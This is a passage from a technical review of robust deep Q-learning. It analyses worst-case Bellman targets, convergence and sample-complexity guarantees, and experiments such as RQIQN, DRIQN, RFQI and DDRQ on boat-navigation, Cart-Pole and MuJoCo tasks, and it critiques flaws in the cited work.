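This term has the opposite sign. They describe it as a correction to the prediction instead of the target, and state that it still widens the distribution. But their algorithm adds it to the target side, so the fitted network becomes narrower. With target quantiles of 2, 5 and 8 and $\epsilon=1$, the fitted values would be:

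| Version | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| Largest distance | 1.20 | 5.00 | 8.80 |
| Order 2, as derived | 0.67 | 5.00 | 9.33 |
| Order 2, as implemented | 2.44 | 5.00 | 7.56 |

The experiments use the implemented order-2 version by default. On the Atari game Qbert, it did better than the largest-distance version, which does follow the derivation. If the code matches the printed formula, the theorem does not explain the gains, and a narrower distribution may even have caused them.

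The clearest results come from a simulation in which a boat must reach a goal among ten obstacles and eight whirlpools it cannot see. Zhang and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested each on 500 layouts. RQIQN reached the goal in 83.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.8 per cent for IQN and 67.2 per cent for DQN. When the agents became more cautious near obstacles, RQIQN's rate rose to 85.6 per cent and IQN's to 71.0 per cent.

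One bad training run may account for much of this gap. IQN ran out of time in 13.3 per cent of episodes, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points across the five agents. One would expect these numbers if a single agent timed out in about two thirds of its episodes and the others almost never did. The other four would then have reached the goal about 75 per cent of the time, or about 81 per cent with the cautious setting. RQIQN would still be ahead. Its much steadier training is also useful in itself, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points in its success rate, against 22.7 for IQN.

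On nine Atari games, with three runs each, RQIQN improved on IQN in most cases but did worse on NameThisGame. Zhang and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final scores. The emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, but this is a standard setting, and the agents also train with it. The whirlpools push the boat off course, but the experiment does not compare performance as the currents differ more from those in training. The radius also shrinks during training, from 0.67 to about 0.05 in the boat task, so even the uncertainty set over returns has almost disappeared by the final policy.

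### DRIQN: a worst case over groups of data

DRIQN (distributionally robust implicit quantile network) uses the same type of boat simulator but adds noise to the sensors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each episode has one kind of noise, which depends on conditions such as the weather. They divide the replay buffer into groups by noise type and minimise the loss of the worst group:

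$$\min_\theta\ \max_j\ \bar L_j(\theta).$$

Here $\bar L_j(\theta)$ is the average IQN loss over the transitions in group $j$. The IQN loss for each transition is unchanged, so the worst case is taken only over the groups.

The algorithm uses data from every group, because training on the worst group alone would waste the rest. It approximates each group's loss as linear near the network's current weights and looks for a short step that lowers the largest of these approximate losses. The solution combines the groups' gradients, using group weights that minimise half the squared length of the combined gradient, minus the weighted average loss. If two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.6, and their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, the group weights are 0.7 and 0.3. This calculation has one variable per group, so it takes little compute even for a large network.

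DRIQN applies the combined gradient only to the network's last layer. At the highest noise level, it reached the goal in 42 per cent of episodes, compared with 37 per cent for IQN, which has no robust objective. A version of DRIQN that used the combined gradient in every layer reached the goal in only 22 per cent. This version follows the stated objective most closely but did worse than IQN, which makes it doubtful that protecting the worst group explains DRIQN's improvement.

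| Noise level | IQN success | DRIQN success | IQN collisions | DRIQN collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 63% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 42% | 57% | 55% |

These are averages over nine training runs for agents that choose the action with the highest mean return. The paper's headline gains are a 13.51 per cent higher success rate and a 12.28 per cent lower collision rate, but no single agent achieved both. The first is the rise from 37 to 42 per cent, relative to 37. The second compares IQN's 57 per cent collision rate with the 50 per cent of a more cautious DRIQN agent, which reached the goal only 30 per cent of the time. At the highest noise level, DRIQN's successful trips were also shorter, at 94 seconds against 145. With two more kinds of noise, which imitated faulty sensors, DRIQN succeeded in 58 per cent of episodes and IQN in 54 per cent.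 Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread of success rates across runs, so differences of 2 to 5 points could be partly chance.

The groups differ in their sensor readings, not in how the boat moves. One could instead define them by dynamics, for example by collecting data from boats with different engines, but minimising the worst group's loss would still not produce a robust target. In the earlier example with three pole lengths, the ordinary labels for the same state and action were 11.8, 9.1 and 4.6. The robust target is the lowest label, 4.6, but the prediction that minimises the worst group's squared error is 8.2, halfway between the highest and lowest labels. That prediction is about equally wrong for the two extreme poles and far too high for the most dangerous one.

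## What is guaranteed about the resulting policy?

When the worst case is taken over transition models, solving the robust Bellman equation exactly gives a greedy policy with the best possible worst-case value. Every guarantee in this setting starts from that result, but a deep network solves the equation only approximately, from limited data, and each approximation weakens the guarantee.

### The robust Bellman operator is a contraction

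Write $\mathcal T$ for the robust Bellman operator and $\|Q-Q'\|_\infty$ for the largest difference between two Q-functions over all state-action pairs. The operator brings any two Q-functions closer together:

$$\|\mathcal TQ-\mathcal TQ'\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|Q-Q'\|_\infty.$$

To prove this, let $D=\|Q-Q'\|_\infty$, $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ and $V'(s)=\max_aQ'(s,a)$.

1. In every state $V\le V'+D$, because raising each action's value by at most $D$ raises the maximum by at most $D$.
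2. Averaging over next states preserves the inequality. For every model $p$ in the uncertainty set, $\mathbb E_p[V]\le\mathbb E_p[V']+D$.
3. Let $p$ be the worst model for $V'$. The right-hand side is then $\min_q\mathbb E_q[V']+D$, and the left-hand side is at least $\min_q\mathbb E_q[V]$.
4. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the reward gives $\mathcal TQ\le\mathcal TQ'+\gamma D$. Exchanging $Q$ and $Q'$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

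The proof does not depend on the shape of the uncertainty set, so it covers a list of simulators as well as a ball. It does require every member of the set to be a probability distribution, with nonnegative entries that sum to 1.

The robust Bellman equation has only one solution, because two solutions at distance $D$ would satisfy $D\le\gamma D$, which is possible only if $D=0$ when $\gamma<1$. After $k$ exact updates, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, 66 updates bring the error below 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9$, and 917 do so at $\gamma=0.99$. Lu and colleagues prove the same convergence for continuous states and Sinkhorn balls.

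Convergence alone doesn't show that an algorithm has found the robust solution. The one-sample KL target, which equals the ordinary target, also gives a contraction, so training on it can converge to a Q-function with no robustness.

### A floor under the value

The exact robust value of a policy is a lower bound on its value in every model in the uncertainty set. In the three-state example, suppose the probability $p$ that action 1 leads to the good state is between 0.47 and 0.57. The robust policy takes action 1, and its guaranteed value at $\gamma=0.9$ is 2.23. If the true $p$ is 0.2, which is outside the set, the policy's value is 0.95.

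The guaranteed value can also be far below what the policy earns. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and never falls in the simulator, has a nominal value of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 with a fail state contains a model in which the robot falls with probability 0.1 at every step, so its robust value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.9)=9.17$. A real robot that never falls still earns 100, so the guaranteed 9.17 is a poor estimate of its return.

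If the real robot falls with probability 0.11 on each step, the guarantee no longer applies, but the robot still earns 8.41. A KL ball cannot add falls that the simulator never produces, so the robust value under a KL ball stays at 100, more than ten times what a robot that falls one step in ten would earn.

These guarantees apply only to the exact robust value. A trained network may overestimate that value, and its output is then not a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's return.

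### From update error to policy loss

Suppose each round of training produces a Q-function that differs by at most $\eta$, at every state and action, from the exact robust update of the previous Q-function. Lu and colleagues first bound the resulting error in the Q-function, then use that bound to work out the effect on the policy.

Let $e_k$ be the largest difference between $Q_k$ and the robust optimum. The contraction shrinks the old error by $\gamma$, and the round adds at most $\eta$, so $e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k+\eta$. Repeating this $K$ times gives

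$$e_K\le\gamma^Ke_0+\eta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\gamma^Ke_0+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now take a Q-function whose largest error is $e$ and follow its greedy policy. The network may rate the best action too low by $e$ and another action too high by $e$, so the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most $2e$. The agent can repeat this mistake at every later step. If $\Delta$ is the largest loss in worst-case value over all starting states, then $\Delta\le2e+\gamma\Delta$, and so

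$$\Delta\le\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

After many rounds, $e$ is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and the policy loss is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this means:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Q-error allowed by $\eta=0.01$ | Policy loss allowed by $\eta=0.01$ | $\eta$ needed to keep the loss below 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.005 |
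| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.0005 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the policy loss is 200, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound would hold even for an agent that acted at random. A useful bound would need updates accurate to within 0.0005, when values can be as large as 100.

The actual loss may be much smaller, because the bound assumes that the errors lead the agent to choose a worse action at every step. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than $2e$ in every state, the greedy policy is optimal. Gaps this large are less likely when time steps are short, since one action then changes little and the agent can correct it a moment later.

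With continuous actions, an actor network may choose an action whose Q-value, as estimated by the critic, is up to $\xi$ below the maximum. This raises the bound to $(2e+\xi)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a $\xi$ of 0.1 adds 10 to the bound. One could search a grid of actions instead. If the optimal Q-value changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, and every action lies within $h$ of a grid point, the grid adds at most $\gamma Lh/(1-\gamma)$ to the Q-error. But with ten grid points per dimension, a five-dimensional grid has 100,000 actions.

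### Which of these errors are small?

For RDQN, Lu and colleagues split the update error $\eta$ into five parts.

| Source of error | What we know about its size |
|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the robust update | Some network is accurate enough, but nothing bounds the error of the one chosen |
| The program estimates the target from a finite set of candidates and discards some transitions | More candidates help, but discarding can leave a bias |
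| The search for the dual variable stops early | The problem is concave in one variable, so the program can make this error small |
| Training stops before reaching the best fit | No bound for gradient descent on a deep network |
| Each label uses one observed next state | Measured at a few states for one trained agent, and more computation does not remove it |

Only the error from the search for the dual variable is easy to control. The error from using one next state can be large. In the robot example with a gap in the floor, it raised the target by 0.83, from 2.5 to 3.33. If 0.83 were the best available bound on this error everywhere, the bound on the Q-error at $\gamma=0.9$ would be 8.3, even with every other error at zero.

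The theorem also requires each bound to hold at every state and action, whereas training reduces an average squared error over a replay buffer collected from the nominal model. Under a worst-case model, the agent may reach states that are rare in the buffer, where the network's errors can be much larger than the average. Lu and colleagues state that their bounds do not establish that RDQN meets these conditions.

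### A convergence condition for proxy sets

The contraction proof fails when the models aren't probability distributions. Roy and colleagues have this problem because they add a fixed correction to the ordinary target and minimise over a proxy region that doesn't enforce the limits on probabilities. They measure its severity by $\beta$, the largest distance from a point in the proxy region to the nearest point in the true region, where distance is the sum of absolute differences.

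The proxy adds at most $\gamma\beta$ times the largest Q-value to each update. If $Q'$ is the solution with the proxy and $d$ its distance from the robust optimum $Q^*$, then

$$d\le\gamma d+\gamma\beta\|Q'\|_\infty\le\gamma d+\gamma\beta\big(\|Q^*\|_\infty+d\big).$$

Solving for $d$ gives their bound on the relative error:

$$\frac{d}{\|Q^*\|_\infty}\le\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)},\qquad\text{provided that }\gamma(1+\beta)<1.$$

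Under this condition and the usual conditions on step sizes, their tabular Q-learning converges to $Q'$ with probability 1.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$, the relative error can reach 0.82. At $\gamma=0.99$, the condition requires $\beta$ below about 0.0101, or below about 0.0009 to keep the relative error under 10 per cent. Roy and colleagues call the result an "approximately optimal policy", but their definition compares Q-values. Converting a Q-value error into a bound on policy loss multiplies it by $2/(1-\gamma)$, so a relative error of 0.82 at $\gamma=0.9$ again gives a vacuous bound.

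Values of $\beta$ this small are hard to get. For example, if the region can move 0.1 of probability between any two states and an action has one certain outcome, the proxy can raise that outcome's probability to 1.1 and lower another's to −0.1. The nearest valid change is 0.2 away, so $\beta=0.2$ and the condition fails for any discount factor above 0.83. With this region, $\beta$ is zero only if every action leads to every state with probability at least 0.1, which is possible only with ten states or fewer.

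The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. When every state and action has the same region, the correction leaves the ordinary policy unchanged, and the exact updates converge for any discount factor below 1.

### Why linear functions cause trouble

A linear function is the natural step between a table and a deep network. It estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of features such as position and speed. A Bellman update usually produces a function that can't be written as a weighted sum of the same features. The algorithm therefore projects the result, which means replacing it with the weighted sum that has the smallest squared error, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the data.

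The robust operator shrinks the largest error, but the projection can increase it, so the two steps together may not converge. Ordinary evaluation of a fixed policy avoids this problem if the data come from that policy. The Bellman update then also shrinks the error weighted by how often each state is visited, and the projection cannot increase that weighted error. This argument fails in the robust case because the worst-case model visits states with different frequencies from the data. Roy and colleagues observe that robust methods are therefore always "off-policy", meaning that they learn about one pattern of behaviour from data on another.

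They adopt an assumption that Tamar, Mannor and Xu used in 2014 to get past this obstacle. There must be a constant $\alpha<1$ such that, for every model $q$ in the uncertainty set and every next state $s'$,

$$\gamma\,q(s')\le\alpha\,\hat p(s'),$$

where $\hat p$ is the distribution of next states in the data. No model may then raise the probability of any next state by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. That factor is 1.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

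In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, the total-variation adversary of radius 0.1 doubles the probability of the worst state from 0.1 to 0.2. The assumption would permit this only with a discount factor below 0.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, the adversary could raise that probability only to about 0.101. The assumption also rules out any transition that never occurs in the data, but designers often worry about such transitions.

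Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might appear "artificially restrictive". When it holds and the proxy region is exact, the projected solution's error is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of the best linear fit. Summing the inequality over all next states shows $\alpha$ is at least $\gamma$, so this factor is at least 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. With an inexact proxy, their theorem requires $\alpha^2+\gamma^2\beta^2<1/2$, which cannot hold for any discount factor above 0.71.

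### The projected loss

Their alternative avoids the assumption by minimising a loss directly. The mean squared robust projected Bellman error of a value function $v_\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{MSRPBE}(\theta)=\big\|v_\theta-\Pi\,\widehat{\mathcal T}_\pi v_\theta\big\|_\xi^2,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the robust update for a fixed policy $\pi$ with the proxy region, $\Pi$ is the projection, and $\xi$ contains the visiting frequencies. For a neural network, $\Pi$ projects onto the functions reachable by small changes of the weights. The gradient contains a product of averages, which a single transition cannot estimate without bias. The algorithm therefore keeps a second set of weights for one of these averages and updates it faster than $\theta$.

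According to the convergence theorem, $\theta$ approaches the stable equilibria of this gradient descent, which include every $\theta$ with zero loss. For a nonlinear network, the equilibria may also include local minima with positive loss, where the robust Bellman equation doesn't hold even after projection.

Zero loss doesn't guarantee robustness either. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 at every step and state B gives 0, each state leads back to itself, and both appear equally often in the data. The only feature is a constant, so the value function must assign both states the same value. At $\gamma=0.9$, the projected loss is zero when that value is 5. The uncertainty set doesn't affect this result, because the projection removes the difference in value between the states, and the worst case depends on that difference. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the true robust values are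 5.26 for A and 0 for B.

The loss evaluates one fixed policy, so minimising it does not find a robust policy. Roy and colleagues assume the same uncertainty region everywhere for these algorithms, so the correction is again only a constant.

The convergence proof also has a gap. One step bounds how far the worst-case gradient moves when the weights change, but omits the change in the worst-case model. For linear features, that step would imply that the worst-case model never changes. The argument looks repairable when the uncertainty region is a ball, because the worst point then moves smoothly unless all the state values are equal, but in a region with corners the worst point can jump between corners.

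### How much data a table needs

The sharpest results are for problems small enough to store the values in a table. Suppose a simulator can draw a next state for any pairing of $S$ states and $A$ actions. One approach is to estimate all the nominal transition probabilities, then apply the robust update to the estimated model. Chen and colleagues give the number of samples this approach needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) gives a bound for Q-learning that never stores the transition probabilities.

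The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the sample requirements scale, not how many samples to collect. The radius is $\rho$, and the chi-square divergence is defined without the factor of one half.

| Problem and method | Total samples | Multiple of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ at $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, estimated model | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | 1 million |
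| Total variation, estimated model | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\varepsilon^2}$ | 100,000 |
| Chi-square, estimated model | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | 33 million |
| Ordinary, Q-learning | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | 100 million |
| Total variation, Q-learning | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\varepsilon^2}$ | 10 million |

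Learning a robust policy under total variation can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one. The adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability $\rho$, which brings the values of good and bad states closer together. If $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest robust values, then $D\le1+\gamma(1-\rho)D$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, $D$ is at most 9.17, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. A smaller range of values means less noise to average out. Increasing $\rho$ tightens the bound on $D$ but also lowers the guaranteed value.

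The chi-square target is more sensitive than the total-variation target to errors in the estimated model. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100, except for a 0.1 per cent chance of a state worth 0. A sample of 500 next states misses the bad outcome 61 per cent of the time. Missing it raises the ordinary mean by 0.1, and also raises the total-variation value by 0.1 if the lowest value is known. The chi-square value subtracts $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation, which is 3.16 under the true probabilities but 0 in such a sample, so it rises by 1.1.

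For total variation, Chen and colleagues give a lower bound that matches the estimated-model result, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For chi-square, the upper and lower bounds match for very small radii and for radii above about 1. For radii in between, they differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Q-learning from a single run

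Jiao and Li's main result holds without a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state. The algorithm learns from one continuous run and turns each observed next state into a sample from the worst-case model. To imitate the total-variation adversary, it sometimes replaces a good next state with the lowest-value one.

With next states worth 10, 6 and 0 and a radius of 0.1, it replaces one in seven observations of the state worth 10 with the state worth 0 and keeps the rest unchanged. The state worth 10 has probability 0.7, so this moves exactly 0.1 of probability. The average value is then the correct 7.2, and each label still uses a single observed transition.

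For each state and action, the algorithm must learn which next states to replace and how often. It estimates these settings in stages. Each stage uses a fixed value function from an earlier stage, so the correct settings don't change while the algorithm is estimating them. Storing the settings takes memory proportional to $SA$, while an estimated model needs up to $S^2A$ numbers. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is a few tens of thousands of numbers for the settings and up to 10 million for the model.

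Up to constants and logarithms, the number of steps needed for every Q-value to be within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum is

$$\frac{n+t_{\mathrm{mix}}/(1-\gamma)}{\mu_{\min}},\qquad\text{where}\quad n=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2\,\max\{\rho,\,1-\gamma\}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair, and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is roughly how long the starting point keeps influencing the run. For comparison, Jiao and Li quote a bound for a 2023 chi-square algorithm by Yang and colleagues that grows as $1/\mu_{\min}^9$. If the rarest pair accounts for a thousandth of the steps, that factor is $10^{27}$, compared with 1,000 for $1/\mu_{\min}$. The two bounds concern different uncertainty sets, and both are upper limits, so the gap reflects the proofs more than how the algorithms would compare in practice.

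For the KL divergence, the best bound they list on the number of samples Q-learning needs grows as $1/p_{\min}^3$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nominal transition probability, and it holds only for radii small compared with $p_{\min}$. A single rare transition therefore increases the data needed and limits how much model mismatch the guarantee covers.

Jiao and Li describe their bound as nearly optimal, a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ above the lower limit. But it bounds the Q-error, while the estimated-model results bound the loss of the policy. By the argument above, guaranteeing a policy loss below 1 at $\gamma=0.99$ requires a Q-error below 0.005, which makes the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term 40,000 times larger than it would be for a Q-error of 1. A sharper analysis might avoid some of this increase.

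The bound also becomes infinite if the run never visits some state-action pair. With continuous states, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero, so the theorem does not apply to states such as camera images or a robot's joint angles.

### Average errors and data coverage

For large state spaces, Panaganti and colleagues prove that RFQI, which learns a dual function from a fixed dataset, finds a near-optimal robust policy. They bound the average error over the data instead of the largest error, which requires assumptions about the data and the functions.

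Under the coverage assumption, no policy acting in the nominal model visits any state-action pair more than $\sqrt C$ times as often as the pair appears in the data. A dataset from one cautious controller would violate this assumption, because some other policy would soon reach situations the controller always avoided.

Coverage of the nominal model is enough, even though the guarantee concerns other models, because the total-variation adversary moves probability only to the fail state. It never makes any other state more likely than in the nominal model. For two value functions $V$ and $V'$ that are both 0 in the fail state, the worst-case means therefore differ by at most $\mathbb E_p|V-V'|$, where $p$ is the nominal distribution, and errors spread only along paths that the nominal model can produce. Without the fail state, the adversary could concentrate probability on a state where the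 network's value estimate happens to be wrong.

The completeness assumption requires that the Q-network can approximate the robust Bellman update of every function it can represent, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_c$ over the data. Using a larger network doesn't automatically help, because it must also approximate the updates of the additional functions it can represent.

Suppose every round has a root-mean-square error of $\eta$ over the data, and no distribution of states and actions that arises along the way is more than $B$ times as concentrated as the data. Errors then accumulate roughly as in the earlier derivation, so the Q-error is at most about $\sqrt B\,\eta/(1-\gamma)$ on average, and the policy loss is at most about $2\sqrt B\,\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound on the policy loss is still 200 with perfect coverage and 2,000 with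 $B=100$. However, $\eta$ is now an average, which more data can reduce and which a programmer can estimate on held-out transitions.

Panaganti and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of samples that depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in each class, so the requirement stays manageable even when the classes are exponentially large. But the guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the best function in each class at every round.

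### What this leaves for a deep network

For deep networks, the firmest result is that an accurate network exists. Lu and colleagues prove that if the set of states is bounded, then for any tolerance some network has a robust Bellman error below that tolerance at every state and action. The output of any such network differs from the robust optimal Q-function by at most the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$. The proof doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will produce it.

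The proofs about learning cover procedures that differ from deep Q-learning as it is used in practice. RFQI's theorem assumes a full optimisation in each round, but its implementation takes one gradient step at a time on both the dual network and the Q-networks. Roy and colleagues' theorem allows nonlinear networks, but it applies to evaluating a fixed policy with a gradient that includes second derivatives of the network. Deep Q-learning instead changes its policy during training and treats the target as a constant.

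A programmer can't easily fill the gap by testing the trained network. Measuring the robust Bellman error at sampled states gives an estimate of the average error, but only a lower bound on the largest one. At $\gamma=0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 at a single state makes the uniform bound on the policy loss vacuous. The theory justifies the robust target as the right quantity to fit, but none of these theorems guarantees a worst-case return for a network trained by gradient descent.

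## Do robust losses beat ordinary deep Q-learning when the physics change?

On simulated control tasks, robust losses usually beat ordinary deep Q-learning once the physics differ enough from training. It is much less clear that the worst-case target causes the improvement, because most of the experiments also change other things.

### How to test a frozen policy

To test robustness, experimenters usually train each agent at one physical setting, such as a 0.5-metre pole. They then freeze the network's weights, change one simulator parameter and record the average return over many episodes. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve of return against pole length, cart mass or motor strength. Another version keeps the physics fixed and replaces a fraction of the agent's actions with random ones to imitate unreliable motors.

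The result can depend on which settings the experimenter includes. Suppose an ordinary agent scores 200 with the original pole and 100 with a longer one, while a robust agent scores 180 with both. The robust agent scores higher on average only if the longer pole is used more than a fifth of the time. It would therefore look better on a graph that shows mostly extreme lengths, even if the designer expects only small errors in the pole's length.

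A fair comparison gives the agents the same network architecture, amount of training and tuning effort. It also trains each agent several times from different random weights, because these can lead to very different policies. Averaging over hundreds of test episodes with one trained network does not account for this variation.

The agents should also have the same information about the alternative physics. A robust agent whose targets use five pole lengths has an advantage over an ordinary agent that has seen only one, even if taking the minimum contributes nothing. To separate the two effects, the experimenter needs an ordinary agent trained with domain randomisation, in a simulator that draws a new pole length for each episode. Most of the main experiments with neural networks lack this baseline:

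| Method | Tasks | Averages over | Baselines that trained on several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-DQN and Deep-RoK | Cart-Pole | 500 test episodes | None |
| Robust Options DQN | Cart-Pole, Acrobot | 100 test episodes per setting | None |
| DDRQ | Cart-Pole, LunarLander | 100 random seeds | Soft-robust DQN |
| RFQI | Cart-Pole, Hopper, Half-Cheetah | 20 random seeds | Soft-robust agents on Cart-Pole and in one Hopper test |
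| Robust actor-critic (2019) | Nine control tasks | 5 training runs | Soft-robust agent on all nine, domain randomisation on two |

### Cart-Pole with many pole lengths

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor trained RTD-DQN, Deep-RoK and an ordinary baseline on Cart-Pole for 700 episodes each. The baseline was Double DQN, a variant of DQN that chooses the best next action with one network and values it with another. It trained only with a 0.5-metre pole and a 1.5-kilogram cart. The robust agents' targets used pole lengths from 0.2 to 1.4 metres and cart masses from 0.1 to 7 kilograms. The test ran for 500 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the pole stayed up for more than 195 of the 200 steps. During the test, all the agents still took a random action a tenth of the time.

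The results appear only in graphs. Double DQN did well near the parameter values it was trained on and poorly at the extremes. RTD-DQN kept a high score over a wider range, and Deep-RoK did so over the widest. The error bars show the spread across test episodes, so they do not indicate whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of worst-case training from the effect of exposure to more models. Over 700 episodes, the robust agents drew 3,500 pole lengths and 3,500 cart masses for their targets, while Double DQN used one of each. A Double DQN agent trained with a new pole and cart in every episode might have done just as well. The robust agents were also given the range of physics in advance, and their good results were for values within that range.

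The Robust Options DQN, from the 2018 options paper by Mankowitz and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because its baseline, Option DQN, has the same network and differs mainly in the target. During training, which lasted at most 3,000 episodes, both agents acted only with a 0.5-metre pole in Cart-Pole and a 1-kilogram arm link in Acrobot. The tests used poles up to 5 metres long and links of up to 5.5 kilograms.

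Option DQN solved both tasks at the training values but got worse as the physics changed, especially in Cart-Pole. The robust version solved both tasks across the whole range. The paper again reports these results only as curves. It also plots a plain DQN with a single last layer shared by both tasks, but that agent had trouble learning the two tasks at once even without a change in physics, so outperforming it is not evidence of robustness. Option DQN did not train on varied physics either, so the robust version's gain could again come from training on more models.

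Worst-case training may also hurt performance at ordinary settings. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* describes options learned this way as overly conservative when the physical parameter has an average value.

### A non-robust agent that coped with a tenfold change

Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent on Cart-Pole. It described the state using eight ranges of pole angle and five of angular velocity, and ignored the cart's position and speed. Its policy divided the combinations of angle and angular velocity with a straight line, mostly pushing right on one side and left on the other. They trained it with ordinary targets on only a 0.5-metre pole, and were surprised that it solved the task for every length up to 5 metres. It still did so when they searched over all its learning settings.

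They attribute this to the coarseness of the policy. A different pole changes the next state slightly, but that state usually falls on the same side of the line, so the agent still pushes the right way. Their deep network lacked this natural robustness.

This makes Cart-Pole a weak test of robust losses. One policy works across a tenfold range of pole lengths, and an agent can find it while considering only one length. A robust loss might therefore help by leading a flexible network to learn a simpler policy, and other ways of simplifying the policy might work too. A comparison with a smaller network, or with one trained for less time, would show whether the minimum adds anything.

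### Agents that train on the nominal model alone

DDRQ and RFQI are trained without access to the alternative physics, so exposure to more models cannot explain their results. Both papers compare them with soft-robust DQN, which learns from several models but uses the average over them instead of the worst case.

Liang and colleagues tested DDRQ on Cart-Pole and LunarLander, a game where the agent fires engines to land a small craft. They replaced up to 100 per cent of actions with random ones in Cart-Pole and up to 60 per cent in LunarLander. They also cut the lander's engine power by up to 60 per cent and weakened the push on the cart, over a range given as 0.2 to 0.8. Ordinary DQN and fitted Q-iteration (FQI) did significantly worse even under slight changes. DDRQ did about as well as soft-robust DQN on both tasks and about as well as RFQI on Cart-Pole. This is the best-replicated of the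 deep Q-learning comparisons, with 100 random seeds, but the paper gives only curves, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

RFQI did badly on LunarLander. Liang and colleagues suggest that its total-variation set suits the task less well than their more flexible family of sets. A more specific possible cause is RFQI's assumption that no state is worth less than 0. A crash in LunarLander gives a reward of −100, so a state just before an unavoidable crash is worth about −100. With the radius of 0.3 used in this test, if the next state is certain and worth −100, the best dual variable is also −100 and the formula returns −70. The supposedly worst-case target then understates how bad a coming crash is, unless the program prevents the dual variable from going below 0.

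Panaganti and colleagues give more numbers for RFQI in their own experiments. On Cart-Pole, RFQI's average return was 75 per cent higher than FQI's when 40 per cent of actions were random, and it was similar to that of soft-robust DQN. They also tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner:

| Change in the simulator | FQI return | RFQI return |
|---|---|---|
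| Hopper, foot joint stiffness 15 instead of 0 | About 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | About 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | About 5,500 |

The paper picks out these examples from its curves. RFQI had no clear advantage over FQI under changes to Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness, or to Half-Cheetah's damping or friction. The shaded bands in the main graphs cover half a standard deviation on either side of the average, so they are half as wide as the more usual bands of one standard deviation.

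RFQI and FQI learned from the same transitions in each test, so they are easier to compare than an online agent and an offline one. TD3, an online method for continuous actions, did well near Hopper's original settings but lost more of its return as the changes grew. It is harder to compare with RFQI because RFQI's data came from a policy trained with Hopper's actuators limited to 85 per cent of their normal range. RFQI may have learned some cautious behaviour from that policy.

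Panaganti and colleagues also tuned RFQI's radius, choosing from five values, while FQI has no such setting. If they judged the radii on the same altered simulators that appear in the graphs, the choice favoured RFQI. The bias should be modest with 20 seeds. If all five radii were equally good and their averages differed only by chance, the highest average would be about a quarter of a standard deviation too high. That is unlikely to explain a return that more than doubles, but it could matter where the curves are close.

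### Do these tests fall inside the uncertainty sets?

An agent can do well under a change outside its uncertainty set, but the robust guarantee does not explain that success. Cart-Pole has two actions, so replacing 40 per cent of the agent's choices with random ones changes the push 20 per cent of the time. The altered model is therefore within a total-variation distance of 0.2 of the nominal one. RFQI used a radius of 0.5 on Cart-Pole, so its set includes this model and even a model in which every action is random.

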